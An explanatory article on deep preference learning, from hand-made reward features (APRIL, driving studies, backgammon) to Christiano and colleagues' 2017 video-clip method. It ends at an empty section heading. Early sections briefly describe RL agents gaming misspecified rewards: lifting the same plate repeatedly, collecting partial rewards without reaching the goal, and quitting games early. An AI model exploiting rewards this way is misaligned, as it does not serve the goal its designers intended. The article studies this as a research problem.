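# Deep preference learning: from hand-made features to the tuning of large language models

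## How a goal can be learned from comparisons

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what people want from their choices between alternatives. A person watches two short clips of a robot, or reads two answers from a chatbot, and picks the better one. The program uses many such choices to estimate a scoring rule, which it can apply to behaviour nobody has looked at. In deep preference learning, a neural network with many layers computes the score. Researchers first tried the idea on robots and games, and developers of large language models have since made it a standard step in turning a text predictor into an assistant.

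The method exists because many goals are easy to recognize but hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Anyone can tell whether a table is clean, but an engineer who wants a robot to clean it has to turn that judgment into a formula over camera pixels and joint angles. A formula simple enough to write usually rewards something slightly different from a clean table.

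### Agents, policies and rewards

The table-cleaning robot, together with the program that controls it, is the *agent*. Several times a second it receives an *observation* (a camera image, the angles of its joints) and carries out an *action* (a command to its motors). The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. It is now usually a neural network that gives a probability to each possible action. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of observations and actions in one complete run, and a *segment* is a second or two cut out of it. A *reward function* gives a number to each step, and the sum over a run is the *return*. A *feature* is a property of the situation that the reward can depend on, such as the number of plates still on the table or the speed of the gripper.

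Reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error. The agent at first acts almost at random and runs many times, while the algorithm adds up the rewards. The algorithm then adjusts the network so that actions followed by a higher return than usual become more probable in similar situations, and actions followed by a lower return become less probable. The agent runs again with the new policy, and the process repeats, sometimes for thousands of hours of simulated experience.

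Nothing in this loop checks whether the reward function serves its purpose. If the robot earns a point for every plate it lifts, a policy of lifting and replacing the same plate all day earns a high reward.

### Writing, demonstrating, comparing

Writing the reward by hand works well when success already has a formula, as in a game with a score. It is harder for a task like cleaning a table. Rewarding a robot only when the table is clean is close to the real goal, but a robot that moves at random almost never earns that reward and so has nothing to learn from. Smaller rewards for partial progress speed up learning but create loopholes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists agents that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and others that left a game early to avoid losing points.

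Alternatively, a person can demonstrate the job by steering the arm through it a few times, and an algorithm then searches for a reward function under which those movements would be optimal. This is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Many reward functions explain the same behaviour; a reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. An expert who always acts optimally reveals which actions are best in the situations that come up, but very little about how much better they are than the alternatives. That can be enough to train a robot for the same kitchen, but it may not be enough for a different one. Somebody also has to be able to demonstrate the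 task, which is hard when the robot has a dozen joints and looks nothing like a human body. Kaufmann and colleagues add that the learner rarely outperforms its demonstrator.

Comparing behavior is easier for people than demonstrating it, because they only have to judge. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes the aim as recovering the same hidden reward function as in inverse reinforcement learning, but from preferences instead of a human policy. Christiano and colleagues point out that having a human score every step directly is impractical for a system that needs thousands of hours of experience. So people judge a small sample, and a *reward model* fitted to their judgments scores everything else.

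Marks out of ten depend on a baseline that can shift. A rater who gives a run seven in the morning may give the same run five after seeing better ones. Comparisons avoid this problem because the rater judges each clip against the other. However, a choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, and it does not indicate which moment in the clip led to the choice.

### The Bradley-Terry model

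Fitting a reward model requires an assumption about how hidden rewards produce visible choices. Let S₁ and S₂ be the summed rewards of two segments. If people always chose the larger sum, a single slip of the finger would rule out the true reward function, so the usual assumption leaves room for error: the person perceives each sum with some random disturbance added and picks whichever looks larger. When the disturbances are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the probability of choosing the first segment comes out as

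P = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S₁ − S₂)))

This is the *Bradley-Terry model*, after a statistics paper of 1952. Rearranged, it reads

ln(P / (1 − P)) = S₁ − S₂

so the log-odds of a choice equal the difference of the scores. Chess players know the principle from Elo ratings, where the gap between two ratings gives the chance of a win. The choice of Gumbel noise is largely a matter of convenience. An ordinary bell curve gives the older Thurstone model, which behaves much the same but lacks such a tidy formula.

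Suppose the reward model assigns two segments total rewards of 3 and 2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73.

Training compares such predictions with the answers people gave. For each comparison the *cross-entropy loss* is

loss = −(μ₁ ln P + μ₂ ln(1 − P))

where μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the person chose the first segment, the reverse if they chose the second, and both are 0.5 for a tie. In the example the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the person agrees with the model and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if not. The algorithm changes the reward model's parameters to make the total over all comparisons as small as possible. Unexpected answers count for more: at this gap a disagreement pulls on the scores with a force of 0.73, and an agreement with 0.27.

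The loss also discourages overconfidence. If 100 people judge this pair and 73 choose the first segment, a gap of 1 gives an average loss of 0.58. A gap of 3 would predict 95 percent agreement, and the 27 dissenters would raise the average loss to 0.86. The loss is lowest when the gap reproduces the observed share. If all 100 agree, there is no best gap, because a wider one always lowers the loss a little further, and programmers have to hold the scores down by other means, such as a penalty on large parameters.

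### What comparisons leave undetermined

Even perfect data of this kind do not completely determine the reward function. If both segments in the example last ten steps, adding 5 to the reward of every step raises the sums to 53 and 52. The gap is still 1, so the prediction is still 0.73. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove that this holds for any constant and any pair of equally long segments, and they show when it causes problems. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is to take the shortest route. Adding 2 to the reward of every step leaves the predicted answers unchanged, but the agent now gains 1 point per step, and the best policy is to stay away from the goal forever.

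The ambiguity is harmless when every run has the same length, and Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why experimenters so often force runs to a fixed length. Comparing segments of different lengths would also determine the constant, because it would no longer cancel. Christiano and colleagues instead shifted their learned rewards to average zero.

The comparisons also leave the scale of the rewards undetermined, though for a different reason. The formula above assumes a fixed amount of noise in people's answers. A more general version multiplies the gap between the two sums by a coefficient β, which is large for a careful judge and near zero for one who answers at random. Sums of 3 and 2 with β = 1 predict 0.73, and so do sums of 6 and 4 with β = 0.5. The answers determine only the product of β and the gap, and separating the two takes a calibration task whose true rewards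 are already known. Most work sets β to 1. This choice has no effect on the ranking of policies when the learned reward is the only term, since doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged, but it matters once a second term is added, as the KL penalty later was in language-model training.

Some noise in the answers is useful. Skalse and colleagues show that noiseless answers reveal only the order of the returns, while noisy ones also reveal their relative size, through how often people disagree. Knox and colleagues describe a gamble where this matters. A safe action pays 0, and a risky one either wins some amount or loses 10, with equal odds. The risk is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. An error-free judge ranks the three outcomes the same way in both cases, with the win first, the safe outcome second and the loss last. A noisy judge's answers would eventually distinguish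 the two cases, but only after a great many comparisons. With β = 1, the judge would prefer the safe outcome to the win about once in 8,100 answers if the win is 9 and once in 60,000 if it is 11. The results of Skalse and colleagues assume unlimited data and exactly the right noise model, and no real project has either.

Summed rewards may not be the best way to model what people prefer. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall but has not yet hit it, so it has lost no points. In the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape and loses some. Under the summed-reward assumption, people should prefer the first clip, but most would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues instead score a segment by its *regret*, which is how far its actions fall short of the best available ones. In a grid-world delivery game tested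 with paid volunteers, regret predicted human choices better than summed rewards did. Regret is harder to use because computing it requires knowing the optimal policy, which is what the learning is meant to find. Summed rewards remain the common choice.

A more basic doubt is whether a single score can represent human preferences. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the idea of a single score to economics and control theory. They object that human preferences drift over time and depend on context, which a fixed function of the situation cannot represent. Bradley-Terry scores also rule out cycles. If people tend to prefer A to B and B to C, the model must predict that they tend to prefer A to C, but groups sometimes prefer C to A.

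### Given features and learned features

So far the reward function could have been any function at all. The simplest useful kind is *linear*: an engineer chooses a few features, and the reward is their weighted sum. For the robot it might be

reward = w₁ × (plates removed) + w₂ × (gripper speed) + w₃ × (distance of the nearest cup from the edge)

The comparisons then have to determine only three numbers, and a few dozen answers can narrow them down considerably. APRIL, a 2012 algorithm for teaching robots through rankings, used hand-made features this way. The weakness is that the engineer may leave out something people care about. Suppose people dislike it when the robot sweeps crumbs onto the floor. None of the three features measures crumbs, so no choice of weights can express the objection. The fitting procedure will treat those answers as noise or, if careless sweeping also tends to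 be fast, penalize speed heavily.

A deep network takes the raw input, here the camera image, and computes the reward through many layers with thousands or millions of adjustable parameters. Its last layer is typically a weighted sum as well, but the quantities in that sum now have to be learned in training too. If crumbs affect people's choices, the network can in principle learn to detect them, so it can fit goals for which nobody has a list of features. This flexibility also means that it needs more data, because a huge number of different networks can fit the same handful of comparisons and still assign different rewards to clips that people haven't judged.

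Christiano and colleagues collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier linear work they built on, using less than ten times as much human time. The larger count is due partly to the network and partly to their raters comparing clips of one or two seconds, which contain less to learn from than the whole trajectories earlier raters judged. Kaufmann and colleagues report that data sets across the field range from tens of labels to millions.

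### Language models as policies

The same method applies to text, with a language model in place of the robot. A *pretrained language model* is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next *token*, which is a word or piece of a word. It writes by picking a probable token, appending it and predicting again. In the terms above, the text so far is the observation, the next token is the action, and the model's probabilities for the next token are the policy.

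Such a model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering a question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave Meta's large pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, and fragments of web pages about gambling law and plant breeding. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through preference training and other tuning, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

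For a factual question like this one, an engineer could at least check the name. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert sets it beside two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two different chatbots. A reader can prefer one of them without being able to define a correct poem, let alone list its features. A reward model for text has one advantage over a reward model for a new robot, because it can start from the pretrained network, which has already learned many features of language from prediction alone. The comparisons then mainly have to establish which of those features people care about.

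## Rewards built from hand-made features, 2011 to 2017

The first researchers to teach robots through preferences had no pretrained network to supply features, so they kept the reward simple enough to fit from a few dozen answers. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) designed *APRIL* with swarms of small robots in mind. An expert can see whether a swarm is behaving well, but nobody knows what reward the swarm's goal implies for a single robot. The expert can't easily demonstrate the right behaviour either, so the remaining option is to judge what the robots do.

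### The APRIL loop

APRIL (active preference-based reinforcement learning) extends a method that the same three researchers published in 2011. The robot carries out a policy while the expert watches and then ranks the run above or below the best one so far. The program adds this ranking to its archive and refits a *utility*, a reward model that scores whole runs instead of single steps. It then uses the utility to pick the next policy to try.

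The program scores a run from a description of it. Akrour and colleagues describe the robot's behaviour rather than the parameters of its policy, which is a small neural network. A tiny change in one parameter can make the robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle, and everything after that is different. At each moment, the robot's sensor readings and motor commands form a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups similar lists together. The program describes a run by the share of time the robot spent in each cluster. When a later run produces a new cluster, all earlier runs get a zero for it.

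These features are only loosely hand-made, because the engineer chooses how to compute them but the clusters come from the data. That choice still limits what the utility can express. For example, time shares don't capture order, so a robot that approaches a charger and then backs away can get the same description as one that backs away first.

The utility is a weighted sum of the time shares, J(u) = w·u, where u is the list of shares and w the list of weights. The program finds the weights by solving a *maximum-margin* problem:

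minimize F(w) = ½‖w‖² + C × (ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … )

subject to w·(better run) − w·(worse run) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0, for every comparison i

Under the constraint, the better run should score at least 1 point more than the worse one. Each ξ measures how far a comparison falls short of that, and C (100 in the experiments) sets how heavily shortfalls are penalized. The first term selects the smallest weights that satisfy the comparisons. A comparison adds no penalty once its gap reaches 1, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss always decreases a little as the gap widens.

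Suppose there are three clusters: driving ahead, turning near a wall and standing still. The expert prefers a run with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to one with shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The preferred run's share is 0.4 higher for driving ahead and 0.4 lower for standing still, so the smallest weights that produce a gap of 1 are 1.25, 0 and −1.25. Turning gets no weight because its share is the same in both runs.

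### Choosing the next run

The 2011 method chose the next policy to run by its score under the fitted weights plus a bonus for being different from the archive. The score alone would not reward trying something new, because any cluster that no run has visited yet has a weight of zero.

APRIL instead uses all the weights that agree with the expert's answers so far. A candidate run beats the current best run under some of these weights and loses under the others. APRIL keeps whichever run the expert prefers, so the *expected utility of selection* is the average, over all the weights in the set, of the higher of the two runs' scores. A strange new run can do well on this measure because it may turn out to be a large improvement, and if it isn't, the expert has wasted only one ranking.

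Computing that average exactly is impractical, so Akrour and colleagues let a single weight vector represent each part of the set. They solve the margin problem twice for each candidate, once as if the expert had ranked the new run above the best one (giving w⁺) and once as if the expert had ranked it below (giving w⁻). The candidate's score is

(w⁺·u_new) / F(w⁺) + (w⁻·u_best) / F(w⁻)

Dividing by F is a rough substitute for multiplying by a probability. If a hypothetical answer is hard to reconcile with the earlier ones, F is large and that half of the formula gets less weight. Because a policy's behavior can vary between runs, the program averages this score over several of them.

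They first tested the rule on an artificial problem with a known target and between 10 and 100 dimensions. It came close to an estimate of the true average that took more computation, but the approximation got worse as the number of dimensions grew, and the rule's advantage over choosing at random began to shrink.

### Fifteen rankings

Akrour and colleagues then ran APRIL on two simulated tasks. In *mountain car*, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In the cancer task, the policy sets a drug dose each month for a year. Higher doses shrink the tumour but poison the patient. Before the simulation's other terms are counted, a full dose reduces the tumour's size by 0.6 and raises the toxicity by 0.6. The policies were neural networks with 37 parameters for the car and 397 for the drug, but this line of work did not use neural networks for the reward.

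The experiments compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning, which received a complete expert run at the start. Inverse reinforcement learning found the optimal policy in its second iteration on the cancer task and in seven iterations on average on the car task. APRIL caught up after 15 rankings in both tasks. CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimizer, did not catch up within the number of iterations tested. All results are averages over 101 repetitions.

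The rankings came from a program, however, not from people. It favoured the treatment that ended with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity, and the car that reached the top sooner or at least got closer to it. Synthetic labels make an experiment repeatable, but they lack the careless mistakes and inconsistencies of human rankings. The figure of fifteen rankings therefore assumes that the rankings contain no errors. Akrour and colleagues left the effect of such errors to later work, along with tests on large robotic problems.

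They also noted that ranking whole runs conceals which fragment the expert disliked.

### Shorter clips

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, asked about pairs of short segments instead, with both segments in a pair starting from the same situation. The segments last 10 or 20 steps in three of their tasks and 300 in the fourth, balancing a bicycle. Those 300 steps cover only a few seconds because the simulator uses very short time steps.

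Their model contains no reward function. It assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the segment that looks more like what this policy would have done. For a candidate policy with parameters θ, let d be the expected distance between a segment and the segments this policy would produce from the same start, adding up the differences in state and action at each step. Then

P(first preferred) = Φ((d(second, θ) − d(first, θ)) / σ)

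where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the amount of noise in the answers. This is the bell-curve version of the choice model, applied to distances instead of summed rewards.

Before any answers, smaller values of θ are more plausible. Each answer then multiplies the plausibility of every θ by the probability of that answer under θ. The result, called the *posterior*, has no simple formula, so Wilson and colleagues sample from it with Hybrid Monte Carlo, a random walk that uses the slope of the posterior to find its peaks. This produces a set of policies that all fit the answers reasonably well.

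Their simpler query rule, *query by disagreement*, takes two policies from this collection and runs both from a random start. If the segments differ enough, the expert compares them. Two policies that fit all the earlier answers but behave differently here can't both be right, so the answer is likely to be informative. A more elaborate rule, *expected belief change*, generates many candidate pairs and estimates how far each possible answer would move the posterior. It usually did slightly better but took about ten times as long to compute.

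Choosing the queries carefully made a large difference in some tasks. In mountain car, it took more than 500 random queries to match 50 chosen by expected belief change, mainly because random pairs often showed nearly identical behaviour. In a task where a two-link robot swings up into a handstand, 25 random queries were enough, so careful selection could add little. It also barely helped in the bicycle task, where the policy had 100 parameters, compared with 12 or 16 in the other tasks. Wilson and colleagues attributed this to the segments being long and all starting close to upright, so that even a random pair shows which policy balances better.

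Their expert was also a program, which compared segments with a hand-designed target policy. It used the same distance measure and the same kind of noise that the learner assumed, so the experiments show that the inference works when its assumptions hold. A person might not judge segments by their similarity to a target. Under the model, the expert would probably reject a segment that balances the bicycle better than the target policy would, but in an unusual way.

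### Weights for driving

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) returned to learning a reward, and tested their method first in simulations and then on people. The task was simulated driving. In her dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh (2017) gives an example of the questions: is one manoeuvre more or less safe than another?

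The reward is a weighted sum of driving features. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), a follow-up on the same problem, lists seven:

- closeness to the centre of the lane
- distance from the edge of the road
- alignment of the car with the road
- distance to other cars
- speed
- being in the right-hand lane
- not driving in reverse

Each one is a formula that an engineer wrote and tuned.

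With a linear reward, each set of weights is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The answer "A is better than B" favours the points where A has the higher score, and these lie on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. If people never made mistakes, the program could discard every point on the other side. Sadigh and colleagues allow for mistakes by using the Bradley-Terry formula. After each answer, the program multiplies the plausibility of every point by the probability that someone with those weights would give that answer. The total plausibility lost is the *volume removed*, and the program looks for the query that it expects to remove the most.

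The method constructs this query by searching directly over the car's possible controls for two new trajectories that obey the physics of the simulator, rather than picking the query from a stored list. The plausibility stays *log-concave* after every answer, which rules out separate peaks and makes sampling easier. Sadigh and colleagues proved a bound on the number of queries needed, and in simulation their method converged faster than alternatives that picked queries at random or did not construct them.

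Volume removal can produce a query that compares a trajectory with itself, as Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*. Suppose half of the plausible weights firmly predict the answer A and the other half firmly predict B. Either answer then removes half of the volume. If A and B are the same trajectory, every set of weights gives each answer a probability of one half, so either answer halves the plausibility of every set. This also removes half of the volume, but the program learns nothing.

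Measuring information directly avoids this:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | weights)

H is the uncertainty in bits. In the even split, the program gives each answer a probability of one half, but each set of weights predicts one answer with certainty, so the gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. For the identical trajectories, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. Subtracting the second term also favours questions that people find easy to answer.

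### Why a few weights made this possible

Each answer gives at most one bit of information, so the number of parameters sets a rough minimum on the number of questions. Narrowing each of four weights to a tenth of its initial range means distinguishing 10⁴ combinations, which takes at least 14 answers. Seven weights take at least 24. Real queries don't split the possibilities perfectly and people make mistakes, so more answers are needed in practice, but a person can still give them in one sitting. The same calculation for a million parameters gives 3.3 million answers. That overstates what networks need, because many settings of their parameters produce almost the same rewards, but it shows why nobody expected to fit a network from a few dozen comparisons.

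Having few parameters also makes it possible to track the remaining uncertainty about the reward. To compare possible queries, the program must predict how each would be answered under the different reward functions that still fit the data. If the reward is linear, it can draw a thousand sets of weights and score any trajectory under all of them with a thousand short sums. Doing the same with deep networks would require a thousand networks. Bıyık and colleagues argue that the extra parameters either make active selection of queries impossible or cancel out its advantage.

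Some researchers found comparisons too slow even for rewards with few parameters. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), Palan, Landolfi and colleagues describe learning a continuous function from binary answers as very inefficient, so they first use demonstrations to narrow the possibilities.

### When the features leave something out

All of these calculations assume that the set includes the right reward function. If it doesn't, the program's measured uncertainty still falls with each answer, because it covers only the weights. The program can end up assigning high probability to the best of several bad options. The query rule makes this problem harder to notice because it selects questions that distinguish between possible weights, not questions that test whether a feature is missing.

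Bıyık and colleagues built a task where this happens. A robot arm plays a kind of mini-golf with eight targets, and each user secretly gives the targets scores from 2 to 9. The robot controls the speed and angle of its shot. If the reward is a weighted sum of speed and angle, the best shot is always as hard or as soft as possible and as far to one side as possible, so no choice of weights makes a target in the middle the best one. An engineer could add the distance to each target as a feature, but the robot isn't given the targets' locations.

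They kept the two features and replaced the weighted sum with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions in which trajectories with similar features are likely to have similar rewards. Data about one shot therefore informs the reward estimates for similar shots, and the reward can peak anywhere. The model also estimates how uncertain each shot's reward is, so the program can still choose its questions by information gain.

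Ten people each answered 15 questions for each of three methods: a Gaussian process with well-chosen questions, a Gaussian process with random questions, and a linear reward with well-chosen questions. They then answered 5 more as a test. The Gaussian process with well-chosen questions predicted 74 percent of the test answers, against 62 percent for each of the others. The users also watched the shot that each method ranked highest and rated it out of 9. The average ratings were 6.9 for the Gaussian process with well-chosen questions, 5.1 for the one with random questions, and 3.4 for the linear reward. Each person answered only five test questions, and the task was designed to defeat a linear reward, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about other tasks. Even so, the results show that good questions can't make up for a reward function of the wrong form.

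A Gaussian process lets the reward depend nonlinearly on the features, but it doesn't add any features. It also requires a lot of computation when there are many features. Bıyık and colleagues say that somebody still has to design the features, and that using the raw trajectory as input is usually unrealistic.

In the driving study by Sadigh and colleagues, all participants ended up with similar reward functions, and the trajectories that these rewards favoured were hard to tell apart. Perhaps people agree about driving, or perhaps the features were too crude to express their differences. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) tested the second explanation. It kept four hand-made features and added a fifth, which a small neural network computed from the car's position across the road, its heading, its speed and its distance to the other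 car.

Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions chosen for them, then a standard test set of 75. Katz and colleagues trained the network on 70 of the 100 answers and used the other 30 to select the best of 40 training attempts. Although the network had 601 parameters, far more than the number of training answers, the learned feature improved predictions for 14 of the 15 drivers by 2 to 21 percent, and the favoured trajectories now differed from person to person. Training failed for the remaining driver, whose answers the hand-made features had already predicted better than anyone else's. That driver's favoured trajectory was also the only one that Katz and colleagues did not consider safe.

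They also found that the network's inputs were missing information. The network received only the distance between the cars, so for one driver the learned feature treated being in front of the other car the same as being behind it. Although a network can combine its inputs in ways the engineer did not think of, it can't recover information that the engineer left out. When the researchers added an input for whether the distance was growing or shrinking, the feature showed that this driver preferred to be in front.

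Katz and colleagues chose the questions using only the four hand-made features and trained the network afterwards, so the learned feature did not help choose them. They also had to stop choosing questions purely by information gain, because it produced questions such as whether a car should keep crashing into its neighbour or leave the road and drive backwards. The answer would have been informative about the weights, but neither option resembles driving. Instead, they drew plausible sets of weights and showed the best trajectory under each.

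### A backgammon network from 1988

Training a neural network on comparisons long predates this work. In 1988, Tesauro's *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* applied the idea to backgammon. An earlier network of his had learned to give each move a score, but people don't naturally think in absolute scores, and someone would have had to rate a vast number of bad moves as well. Recording which move an expert chose was much easier. Each recorded choice marks the chosen move as better than every alternative, typically about 20 of them.

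A network that takes two positions and outputs the better one might rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, or change its choice when the two positions are swapped. Tesauro prevented both problems by building the network from two identical halves. Each half takes only one position and reduces it to a single number, and the output depends on the difference between the two numbers. Modern reward models use the same arrangement.

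Tesauro trained the new network on 400 games in which he had played both sides. In the largest and hardest category of positions, it agreed with his choice 65 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the older network. It had about 300 weights instead of 8,000. It won 64 percent of its games against Gammontool, a commercial program, and about 42 percent against Tesauro, compared with 59 and about 35 percent for the older network. It also made fewer inexplicable blunders.

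Tesauro tried adding hidden layers, which can form new features, but found no improvement and could not explain why. The networks he reported therefore had no hidden layers. Each was a weighted sum of 289 numbers describing the board, and so was linear, like the utility in APRIL.

The comparisons also came from a different source, an expert's own recorded moves, so the method needed someone who could already play well. Nobody judged the network's own moves, so it did not improve through feedback on them. Backgammon made such feedback unnecessary because the rules supply a short list of legal moves, and the program only has to score each one and play the best. A robot arm has no such list, so even with a perfect way to score its behaviour, one would still have to find a policy that scores well.

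## Atari games and simulated robots learned from video clips, 2017

By 2017, deep reinforcement learning could find good policies for video games and simulated robots if someone supplied the reward. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind kept the standard learning algorithms but replaced the reward with a neural network trained on people's choices between short video clips. The basic loop is the same as in APRIL. Most of their additions deal with problems that arise when the reward model is a deep network rather than a handful of weights.

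### Three processes at once

The method consists of three processes that run at the same time:

1. A reinforcement learning algorithm runs the agent in a simulator and adjusts its policy to earn more reward from the current reward model.
2. A second program cuts clips of 1 to 2 seconds from the latest runs and shows them in pairs to a person. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair.
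3. A third program fits the reward model to the answers so far, using the Bradley-Terry model and the cross-entropy loss, and sends the new version to the first process.

The processes run asynchronously, so the agent can practise far more than anyone could watch. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learning to do backflips accumulated about 70 hours of experience while a person answered 900 questions in less than an hour. Those questions showed 45 minutes of footage in 1.5-second clips, about 1 percent of the robot's experience. On Atari, 5,500 comparisons covered roughly half a percent of the 50 million steps each agent played.

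### Networks and algorithms

For the robots, the reward model is a small network with two layers of 64 units. Its input is the simulator's readings, such as positions and velocities, together with the motor commands. It doesn't receive the video that the human judges watch. In these tasks the true reward is at most a quadratic function of the readings, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler reward model would have been enough.

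Atari is therefore the better test of whether a network can find its own features. The network takes in the last four screen images, each reduced to 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. Using several images lets it detect movement, such as the direction of a ball. Four convolutional layers slide small filters across the images, so a pattern produces the same response wherever it appears on the screen. These layers feed into a layer of 64 units and then a single output. This design has more than 60,000 parameters, compared with about seven in the driving reward of Sadigh and colleagues.

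Christiano and colleagues trained the policies with two standard algorithms. For Atari, they used *advantage actor-critic* (A2C), which plays 16 copies of the game in parallel and trains a second network to predict the return from each situation. An action becomes more probable if it led to a higher return than predicted. For the robots, they used *trust region policy optimization* (TRPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy's action probabilities.

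Both algorithms learn only from fresh runs. Other algorithms waste less experience by storing it and learning from it many times, but stored rewards become outdated whenever the reward model changes. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) recalculate the reward of every stored step each time the reward model changes, and report that this greatly reduces both the experience and the human feedback needed.

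### Fitting a large network to few answers

A network with thousands of parameters can memorize 700 answers without learning what people prefer. To detect this, Christiano and colleagues hold out 1/e (about 37 percent) of the comparisons and test the network on them. A penalty on large parameters limits memorization, and the program adjusts the penalty's strength during training to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A higher ratio indicates memorization, while a lower one suggests the penalty is too strong for the network to fit the data. The Atari networks also use *dropout*, which switches off random units during training so that the prediction can't depend on any one of them.

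The reward model is an ensemble of three networks. Each one trains on its own random sample of the comparisons, and the reward is the average of their outputs. If one network learns to score a situation too highly, the other two may not share the error.

Comparisons do not determine the offset or scale of the rewards, so the program shifts the reward model's outputs to average zero and sets their standard deviation to 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. The scale matters because the learning algorithms add an *entropy bonus*, a small extra reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out. Without this bonus, an agent may settle on one way of acting while the reward model is still changing. If the learned rewards were ten times larger, the same bonus would have a tenth of its relative weight.

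Mistakes in this step are hard to notice. Rahtz, an independent programmer who reimplemented the method, describes one in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018). Training failed for a couple of months before Rahtz traced the problem to the normalization of the rewards and the images. The reward model's accuracy had looked fine throughout. Mistakes in normalizing the rewards can leave this accuracy unchanged, because doubling all the rewards or adding a constant doesn't change which clip the model predicts people will choose.

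Another change concerns human error. Under the Bradley-Terry model, mistakes become extremely rare when one clip is much better than the other. Real people sometimes press the wrong key no matter how obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10 percent of answers are random:

P′ = 0.9 × P + 0.1 × 0.5

The correction barely changes a prediction of 0.73, which becomes 0.71. It matters much more when the summed rewards of the two clips are far apart. If they differ by 10, the worse clip has a chance of about 1 in 22,000 of being chosen under the original formula. A person who picks it by accident adds 10 to the loss, and the gradient with respect to the reward difference has a size of almost 1, the maximum. With the correction, the worse clip always has at least a 5 percent chance, so the same mistake adds only 3 to the loss and the gradient is smaller than 0.001.

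### Which clips to show, and when

APRIL and the driving studies chose their questions by checking how the answers would affect many possible sets of weights. Christiano and colleagues do something similar with the three networks of the ensemble. The program considers ten times as many pairs of clips as a person will judge, has every network predict the answer for each pair, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. If the networks predict that the person will prefer the left clip with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the answer will be evidence against at least one of them. If all three predict 0.5, the clips may be equally good, and the program skips the pair.

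They call this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it worked worse than picking pairs at random. Rahtz writes in the notes to the code, *learning from human preferences*, that random pairs also seemed to give a better chance of success in early experiments. One possible reason is that the networks disagree most about strange situations, so the person gives too many answers about those and too few about ordinary play.

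The timing of the questions also matters. The reward model needs some answers before the agent starts training, or the agent will begin by optimizing random rewards. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons use clips from an untrained policy. On Atari the first 500 do, and the reward model trains on them for 200 passes before the agent starts learning. The rate of questions then gradually falls, in the Atari games to half its initial level after 5 million frames and a fifth after 20 million. Later questions are still needed because a better agent reaches situations that the early clips didn't show. For the same reason, the Atari reward model trains only on the latest 3,000 answers, so that old answers don't outweigh new ones.

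Clips of an untrained robot twitching on the floor are hard to judge and contain little information. Lee and colleagues make the first clips people judge more useful by letting the agent explore before anyone gives feedback. During this phase, the agent earns a reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited.

### Removing hints about the goal

In the standard versions of many robot tasks, a run ends when the robot falls over. This reveals part of the goal even if the agent never receives the true reward. For example, an agent whose rewards are positive on average earns more in a longer run, so it may learn to stay upright whether or not anyone prefers that.

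Christiano and colleagues wanted the comparisons to be the only source of information about the goal, so they removed all variable-length episodes. In the robot tasks, a fall lowered the true reward instead of ending the run, and the agent had to learn about this penalty from the comparisons. In the Atari games, the agent got no signal when it lost a life or the game ended. The game still restarted, but the learning algorithm treated it as one continuous run. Removing variable-length episodes also avoided the problem with arbitrary constants that Knox and colleagues later described.

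The researchers also covered the score with a black rectangle in every game, along with the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. In the robot tasks, they removed the usual penalty for using a lot of force, because a person watching a video can't see how much force a motor uses.

### Human answers compared with the true reward

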